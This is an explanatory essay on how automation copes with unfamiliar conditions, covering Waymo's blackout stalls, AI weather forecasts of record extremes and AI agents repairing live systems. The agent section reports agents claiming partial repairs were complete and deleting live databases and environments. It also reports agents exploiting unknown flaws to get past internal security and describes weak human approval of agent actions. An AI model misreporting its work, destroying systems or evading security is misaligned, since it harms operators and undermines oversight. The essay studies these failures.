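Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve it. The vehicles averaged nearly two stops each, so a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is mistaken in referring to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

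Waymo argued that the total overstates its effect on traffic. It said some stops were unrelated to dark signals and resulted from congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary situations such as a crowded merge. Some of the cars that staff retrieved were parked out of the way. Waymo also said it could not always tell whether a car had needed the help it received.

The 96 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes any stop after which the car eventually drove on, whether the stop lasted two minutes or fifty. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. At the city supervisors' hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

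### What the city recorded

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved several cars, and a stalled Waymo blocked public transport in seven, once for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved one of its cars, while the city documented at least four.

These are almost certainly undercounts, since the city's staff were busy. The 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day instead of the usual 2,785, and the fire department received 58 per cent more calls than average. The true number of obstructions probably lies between the city's 42 incidents and Waymo's 1,593 stops. The city said it could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Human drivers also caused gridlock that evening, and neither filing compares them with the robotaxis.

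The clearest evidence comes from dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that delayed its cars, so people who needed a stalled car moved had to wait because so many others had stalled.

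Waymo had some warning. The city said that one evening in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

At the March hearing, a Waymo representative conceded that "we did not perform well in that regard" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

### How a queue gets out of hand

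The cars' driving software mostly handled the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It adds that Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is quite believable, but success in small outages proved little, and simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why.

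Suppose remote staff can clear 1,200 requests an hour and the fleet normally sends 1,000. The staff keep up. If a blackout raises requests to 1,500 an hour, the backlog after one hour is 300. A new request then waits 15 minutes, because 300 is a quarter of what the staff can clear in an hour. More generally, if requests arrive at a rate *λ* and staff clear them at a lower rate *μ*, a request that arrives after *t* hours of overload waits

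(λ − μ) × t / μ

hours. Requests rose by only half, but a wait that had been a matter of seconds grew to a quarter of an hour and would keep growing.

Suppose a blackout makes each affected car send 50 per cent more requests for help. An outage that affects a tenth of the fleet raises requests from 1,000 to 1,050 an hour, and nobody notices. The staff can keep up with any outage that affects less than 40 per cent of the fleet. A company could handle dozens of these smaller outages and conclude, with good evidence, that its procedure works, but that evidence would not show whether the procedure works when an outage affects every car.

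Trouble may have continued after Waymo suspended service partly because a backlog takes time to clear. With the same numbers, if requests fell back to 1,000 an hour once the backlog had reached 300, staff would reduce it by only 200 an hour and need another hour and a half to clear it. Waymo's cars also had to find somewhere to park, and crews had to reach those that could not move.

A real queue can be worse than this one. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind a stalled car may also ask for help, so the backlog can create new requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend their time on cars that cannot move until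 someone frees the car in front. The size of the fleet limits the backlog, because a car already waiting does not send further requests.

Smith also questioned how such a car should be classified. Engineers reserve *level 4* automation for vehicles that can reach a safe state without relying on a person. A car that pauses in a lane of traffic until someone answers, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at level 3.

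Waymo's fixes are mainly meant to reduce the number of requests. It has added an alert for surges and can now mark an area as blacked out, which lets its cars cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. In the example, removing just over three-fifths of the extra requests would have prevented a backlog. But Waymo introduced the confirmations for safety, and it has not said how often its staff told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge whether the dropped confirmations were useful.

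### Was it foreseeable?

In its filing, Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge and said it raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC needed to address in its current review of the rules. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The city agreed with Koopman. It has planned for earthquakes for decades, and an earthquake could cut power and communications at once and start fires that force people to evacuate.

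Nobody could have predicted a substation fire on that Saturday, but it was foreseeable that a large blackout would eventually make many cars request help at once. The blackout caused a correlated failure because all the cars depended on the same fallback. This supports premise B, because Waymo's experience came from smaller outages. It provides little evidence about premise A, because the filings don't show whether people relied on robotaxis more than usual during the blackout, and the city was advising them to stay at home.

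### What regulators have done since

Waymo gave no figures when the CPUC first asked publicly about the blackout, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. The city asked the CPUC to reject that confidentiality claim. It also wanted companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and rehearse them with local agencies.

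The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether automated vehicles may use California's roads, acted first. The rules it announced in April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The rules partly carry out an earlier state law, and the announcement does not mention the blackout, so they can't be described simply as a response to the blackout. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

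Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies. The mayor cited reports that the manual overrides, which let emergency workers move a car themselves, had not worked as designed. The cars were not the only cause, and the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night. Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

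The CPUC has done less. In May its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads. The staff checked whether Waymo's safety plan was complete but did not test whether it would work. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers administrative matters such as permits and airport access and leaves the wider proceeding open.

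In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the ban mainly to cars that drove into construction zones. Later that month Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a storm arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). Pausing early prevents a queue of requests for human help, because cars parked in a depot don't need it.

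Pausing robotaxis also withdraws the service just when some people may need it. Smith told ABC7 that keeping them off the streets could work for a while but not permanently, since a hospital technician still has to get to work in an emergency. A pause does little harm while a city has plenty of human drivers to take over the trips. If robotaxis replace most of those drivers, the city will have lost that fallback.

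## Does automation really perform worse in conditions it has not met?

The best evidence for premise C so far is the behavior of one selling algorithm on one afternoon in 2010. Market crashes and citywide blackouts are too rare to show whether failure is more likely in new conditions. Weather forecasting provides far better data because forecasters make predictions for the whole planet every day, soon find out how wrong they were, and constantly see record-breaking weather somewhere.

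A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion step by step. Most AI models contain no such equations. Engineers instead train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The usual training data is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI forecasting therefore still depends on physics-based models, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that they generally supply its starting conditions too.

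Record-breaking weather lies outside the training data by definition. If a town's July temperature never passed 39 degrees in the training years, the network has no example of 40 degrees there in July. A physics-based model has other weaknesses, such as coarse resolution, but it uses the same equations above 39 degrees as below.

### The case against AI forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models (GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each model gives a single value for each place and time. The test years were 2018 and 2020, and a record was any value beyond the local extreme for that calendar month in 1979–2017.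 In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land, though a single heatwave can account for many of them because each grid cell counts separately.

The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every *lead time* (the interval between a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the models' training data.

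The three AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. A forecaster who checks one against another would therefore catch fewer errors than if the models' errors were independent. Similarly, separately written versions of a program often fail on the same difficult inputs.

All this looks like strong support for premise C, but part of it comes from the way the test chose its cases.

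### Why a perfect forecast can look too low

Suppose that on certain summer days the temperature is equally likely to reach 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The average is 38, so a forecast of 38 is correct on average. If the local record is 39 and we count only the days that broke it, the temperatures are 40 and 42, which average 41, so the same forecast looks 3 degrees too low. If we count only the days above 41, it looks 4 degrees too low.

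This is an effect of outcome selection. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that even an ideal forecast of the average falls short on days chosen because they turned out extreme. Choosing days by a stricter threshold can only widen the shortfall or leave it unchanged. A shortfall that grows with the record margin is therefore not enough to prove that a model has a cap.

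The example also shows why AI models predict too few records. A model that forecasts 38 for all of these days never predicts a record, although two in five of them break it. Engineers usually train single-value AI models to minimise average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which will sometimes reach 42.

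Scoring only the record days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 41 on every one of these summer days would show no bias on the record days but would be 3 degrees too hot overall. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem and ran two checks to address it. In one they selected cases where the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the record, and in the other they counted false alarms as well as misses, and HRES still performed better.

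Zhang then worked with another team on a comparison that looked more closely at false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES against three AI models, including Microsoft's Aurora, on records in 2022. These were the results for heat:

| | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
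|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecast more of the records, but about two-thirds of its record forecasts were wrong. It generally had the smallest errors when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. On a score that also counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, although that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted a record, and much less in how well they distinguished likely records from unlikely ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) similarly found that GraphCast generally beat HRES on monthly records after both received the same kind of statistical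 correction.

The better choice then depends on how much each kind of error costs. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of extreme temperatures and winds in which HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, while ECMWF's own AI model was more valuable when protection was expensive because it raised fewer false alarms.

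### Forecasts that give a range

A forecaster can avoid the choice between 38 and 41 by giving probabilities. In the example, the right probability of a record is 40 per cent. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 0 scores 0.40 and a forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.60, so exaggerating no longer improves the forecaster's score.

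Forecasters get such probabilities by running an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts, and counting how many predict the event. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to struggle with records too, because the ensembles learn from the same past weather. They told Physics World that they were testing such systems. Two other groups published results in October 2026, and for heat these mostly contradict that expectation.

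Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen.

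The physics-based ensemble performed poorly largely because its forecasts were too similar to one another. After a routine statistical correction, it entirely missed between 9 and 16 per cent of records, level with the AI systems. But its Brier score for records improved by only 14 per cent, so the AI systems still led on that measure.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the same physics-based system, also in 2022, to see how they compared further beyond the record. They measured distance from the record in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in local monthly extremes, and used a score that covers both the chance of passing a threshold and the size of the excess. For heat two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based system at the record and 55 to 62 per cent better two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days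 ahead, they scored 2 to 10 per cent better at the record and 26 to 46 per cent better two standard deviations beyond it.

The AI systems' advantage was weaker for wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble for winds at the record level, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5 per cent worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better throughout.

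The AI systems' growing advantage on heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 observations lay two standard deviations beyond the heat record. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI systems gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. When the extreme heat arrived, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they do little for a city in an unprecedented heatwave. The results for extreme cold are better evidence that skill can carry over to unprecedented conditions. On the 203 observations two standard deviations beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's error score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

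### Two versions of the truth

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, often ERA5 or the analysis from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

This choice can decide which model wins. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of Zhang's comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the same set of heat records and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors. These are the typical errors (root mean square) two days ahead, in degrees:

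| | Measured against ERA5 | Measured against the ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES has the largest error of the four models when measured against ERA5 and the smallest when measured against the ECMWF analysis. Zhang's main comparison measured the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the ECMWF analysis, which in this table would mean comparing AI errors of more than 1.4 degrees with an HRES error of 0.87. When Zhang and colleagues measured every model against the ECMWF analysis, HRES still did best, as would be expected from this table. On observed wind records, however, HRES had the smallest errors whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

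The AI ensembles' lead on heat also depends on the dataset. When Wessel and colleagues switched from the ECMWF analysis to ERA5, the results became mixed. Readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a more direct check, although both datasets draw on them. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 19 per cent better three and a half days ahead. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every one of the AI systems' forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

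A better overall score does not guarantee better forecasts of records. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted only 37 heat records for every 100 in ERA5. A standard correction cut its overall error score from 0.96 to 0.69 degrees, but the corrected system predicted 197 records for every 100 in ERA5.

Most of these studies compare AI models with physics-based ones, whereas premise C is about whether a system does worse than its own usual performance. Both kinds of model did worse than usual on record winds. In the 2020 comparison, measured against ERA5, GraphCast's typical error two days ahead was 0.59 metres per second over all cases and 1.59 on record winds. For HRES, it rose from 0.65 to 1.35. Outcome selection probably explains part of both increases, so the true decline in accuracy is probably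 smaller than these figures.

AI models also forecast strong winds poorly in other tests. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the location of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models were mostly better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tended to do better on intensity. They also favour physics-based models for record-breaking events, but their review covers only journal articles and so leaves out both October studies.

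### Accident reports select their cases too

Investigators open a file because something failed, and they rarely write up cases where the automation coped. Accident and incident reports are therefore a skewed sample of how automation performs, like a forecast test that scores only days with record-breaking weather.

Suppose a system fails 10 times in 10,000 ordinary uses, or 0.1 per cent of the time, and five times in crises. Investigators report all 15 failures. If people used the system in 100 crises, it failed in 5 per cent of them, which is 50 times the ordinary rate. If they used it in 5,000, it failed at the ordinary rate. The 15 reports could be identical in both cases, because they leave out the crises in which the system worked.

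Reports can also exaggerate how often automation fails in a crisis, because severe failures are more likely to be reported. If every failure in a crisis does enough harm to prompt a report, but only one ordinary failure in ten does, crisis failures will look ten times as common, relative to ordinary ones, as they are. Hindsight adds another bias, since every accident is unusual in some respect and an investigator who looks for an untested condition will nearly always find one.

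Reports are still good evidence of how a failure happened. The 2010 selling algorithm sped up when other traders resold its contracts, and that would be true even if every other sale had gone smoothly. To learn how often such failures happen, researchers need cases chosen for their conditions, whether or not the automation failed. The 13 earlier incidents in which airliners lost their speed readings are closer to this, as are the 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed during the San Francisco blackout.

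### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Hospitals can check a prediction for every patient, whether or not the patient dies, which avoids selecting cases by their outcome. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) used records of 68,546 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2019 to compare a neural network with a simple regression based on measurements chosen by experts. Lukas measured how often a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, the same kind of measure used for the COVID-19 deterioration score.

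The neural network scored 95.4 per cent on its training data and 76.0 per cent after conditions changed. The regression scored 73.3 per cent in the first period, 71.6 per cent while hospitals were switching to a new diagnosis coding system, and 73.9 per cent in the last period.

The network's fall of 19 points overstates the effect of the changing conditions. A flexible model can memorise its training patients, so the network would have scored lower even on new patients from the same years. It also remained slightly ahead of the regression after its fall, so a hospital that wanted the most accurate ranking of its patients would still have chosen it. Lukas favours the simpler regression because its performance was stable, and stability does make test results easier to trust.

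A second comparison, of models that predict loan defaults, showed a smaller decline. Between 2011 and 2016, the most complex model lost 3.9 points and a simple regression gained 2.0. Lukas argues from such cases that simple models hold up better when the rules of a field keep changing. In a collection of 15 fields, simple models performed better in 8 of the 10 that Lukas classed as changing. Lukas calls this exercise exploratory, and the fields were not a representative sample.

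### What decides whether skill carries over

How well automation performs in new conditions depends partly on what engineers train it to produce. Weather models trained to give a single best guess smooth out extremes, while models that learn from much the same past weather but are trained to give a range of possible outcomes include many more of them. Some of the apparent inability to cope with new conditions therefore came from training models to predict an average.

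A system also needs relevant examples, but they can come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast, which was trained on global data, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. Forecasts get worse when examples are scarce everywhere. Messori and colleagues cite an AI model that forecasts cold spells weeks ahead and did worse on one with an unusual pattern of winds and pressure, which had few parallels in its training data.

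A model does not always need to be trained on events as extreme as those it will face. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall model trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods in the data, including Hurricane Harvey. The model still generated storms beyond the range of its training data. But the researchers supplied the initial rainfall and set the model to produce an extreme storm, so the experiment does not show that it would have predicted Harvey.

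More examples help only if the relationships in the data still hold. Lukas classes weather forecasting as a stable field because its physical laws do not change, and the air obeys the same equations on a record-hot day as on a mild one. In intensive care, a new treatment or diagnosis code can change what the same entry in a patient's record implies about survival. The selling algorithm of 2010 relied on a link between trading volume and willing buyers. That link broke down within minutes, which more data from calm markets would not have revealed.

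## Do AI agents show the same pattern?

An AI agent acts on its own conclusions, whereas a weather model only produces a forecast that people decide how to use. An agent's mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone sees them. The risk depends largely on when people let agents act alone, and on what those agents do when a system already has problems.

### When people give agents more freedom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. Many came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. It was on in about 20 per cent of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions, and in more than 40 per cent among those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more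 often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and watched for problems instead.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The nearest thing to premise A in these data is a comparison of simple and complex tasks. When outside companies' agents built on Claude did the simplest tasks, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic gives two likely reasons: nobody can approve every step of a very long task, and the complex tasks may come from experienced users, who delegate more anyway. In Claude Code, people interrupted more on complex tasks, and the agent stopped to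 ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. A complex task also isn't an emergency, since a programmer who has an agent write a compiler, for example, can throw the result away.

Anthropic also had a model score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Monitoring the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while installing fixes on live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. Agents apparently had more freedom to watch systems than to repair them. Another group, covering fire emergencies and fire safety, scored 5.2 for autonomy, but there is no score for the same users on a normal day to compare it with.

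Users often correct coding agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real coding sessions, people interrupted Claude Code 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of the time and corrected it after about 46 per cent of prompts. They corrected it at much the same rate when they left all the programming to the agent. Yet code from the sessions where the agent did all the programming introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone, so frequent correction was not enough to control the agent well.

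Approval can be an even weaker check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

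Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, but that doesn't explain why people got worse as sessions went on. A long outage could easily produce more than 50 requests. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and an engineer whose company is offline may read more carefully.

A second comparison is weaker because it again involves outcome selection, covering only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. If the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, auto mode would have the higher rate of flagged harm overall.

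On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A change like this can sharply increase reliance in ordinary work, leaving less room for it to rise in an emergency. It then matters more whether people take back control when conditions change. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, although its own experiment gives little reason to expect that review to catch much.

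Heavy workloads may weaken checking further. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. This is only a correlation, and it comes from everyday work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise.

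None of these usage figures compares reliance in emergencies and on normal days, so they don't test premise A for AI agents. A company could test it fairly easily by comparing how often the same engineers let agents act alone during declared outages and in other weeks.

### Who should answer the pager?

Software operations are the best place to look, because outages are frequent and companies record them in detail. Engineers take turns being on call, so an alert can wake them at night to repair a live service. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argued in the blog post *On-Call is Now Theatre* that AI agents should respond first. They would investigate each alert, fix what they could, and page a person only for new problems, with the evidence already assembled. Tane expects that most teams won't do this.

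Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied in August in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects that some teams will adopt the plan and that agents will fix many problems, which will require permission to change live systems without asking. Eventually, the agents will face an incident they can't handle, and their attempted repairs will make it worse before anyone calls a person. The engineers who arrive will have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents did to it. They may even have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

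Hochstein compares this to earlier accidents such as Air France 447, in which complex control systems behaved in ways that confused the people who had to take over. Hochstein also bases the prediction on a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. A colleague who did that to finish a job would seem unreasonable. Hochstein doubts that better models will be easier to predict.

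The two proposals differ mainly over whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. Tane's plan needs the agent to recognise a new problem before it acts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent, and that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it.

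Tane could still be right on average. Suppose a company has 100 outages, and an engineer would take half an hour to fix each one, for a total of 50 hours. An agent fixes 80 of them in 10 minutes each. It gives up on another 15 after 10 minutes and calls an engineer, who needs the usual half hour. These 95 outages take about 23 hours. In the last five, the agent makes things worse. Tane's arrangement reduces total downtime as long as those five last less than 5 hours and 20 minutes on average. The calculation assumes that engineers who now see only 20 outages stay as quick as before, which Bainbridge would doubt. It also counts every hour of downtime equally, though customers may mind one day-long outage more than many short ones.

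### How agents repair systems in tests

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of AI model and agent software on 20 repair tasks. For each task, they started a working business application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service, introduced one or more faults, and kept simulated traffic running. To pass, the agent had to restore normal service within an hour with a lasting repair, without damaging data or changing anything outside its permitted area. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time.

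In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, the agent took every step in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by making a further change that spoiled a good repair. The pass rate rose only from 39.2 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

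One result bears directly on Tane's plan. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared the job finished. An agent ought to call a person in such incidents. The agents were told to make a repair and were scored only on that, so they might ask for help more often if their instructions encouraged it. But an agent that mistakes a partial repair for a complete one would still have no reason to ask.

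*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on overlapping faults, which are less orderly than an outage with a single cause. It introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with new ones arriving four times as fast at the end as at the start. About six were active at any moment. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes it received the accumulated alerts and had less than two minutes to act.

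The test covered nine agents, each with two different models, and one program that followed fixed rules without a language model. None repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time. The best agent got 41.3 out of 100 on a score that also gave credit for grouping alerts and finding causes, and the fixed-rule program came second with 33.5. In seven of the 19 cases, users had worse service than if nobody had intervened. The worst agent increased the number of failed or slow requests by half.

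In an earlier benchmark, SREGym, agents faced one fault at a time and fixed up to 78.5 per cent. The contrast with 2.4 per cent is striking but exaggerates the effect of a crowded emergency. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models and removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so a slow repair earned nothing. It is fairer to compare one agent with itself:

| Faults in the run | Score out of 100 | Faults handled from start to finish |
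|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.9 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 34.8 | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 25.4 | 0% |

The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including how often the agent was able to act, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Still, the evidence supports premise C for AI agents. As faults increased, the agent in the table went from filing about 4 incident reports per turn to about 36, but it still rarely attempted repairs.

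Tian and colleagues did not test a human team, which might also do badly with six faults at once and two minutes to think. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a comparison under calmer conditions in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults and the best automated system 17.9 per cent. On those figures, leaving database repairs to an agent would be a mistake even without a crisis, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

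### Repairs and damage in live systems

Agents have also helped in real outages. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes one in which the company's AI assistant found the cause in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28. This is a single incident, reported by the company that sells the assistant. The cause was a database query written by another AI tool. The query had worked in a test environment and passed automated tests and human review, but it broke the database once real users depended on it.

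Agents have damaged live systems too. The Stack, a technology news site, reports two cases from 2025. An agent made by the software company Replit wiped a customer's live database, which the customer took a couple of hours to restore by hand. Later that year, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage in China of a tool for tracking cloud costs. In the invented example above, two 13-hour outages would use up almost all the time the agent had saved.

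Amazon blames user error because an engineer had given Kiro broader permissions than intended. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls the agent's actions central to what happened. Both explanations can be true. Amazon had designed its approval rule for people. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a human engineer would normally have needed a colleague's approval for such a change, but Kiro's changes did not trigger that requirement.

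The same account mentions a second Amazon outage, in which engineers let another agent, Amazon Q Developer, resolve problems in a live system without intervention. Of these cases, this is the closest to premise A because something was already wrong when the engineers let the agent act freely. However, there is no record of how much freedom they gave it at other times, and the case became known only because it ended badly.

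Developers seem to know what would help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed them on what would make them grant agents more autonomy. 66 per cent of responses mentioned reliability, and 19 per cent mentioned ways to limit or undo damage.

### The outages of November 2026

*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) describes a week of large American outages. On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for users in more than 70 countries. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. On Monday customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and on Tuesday Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

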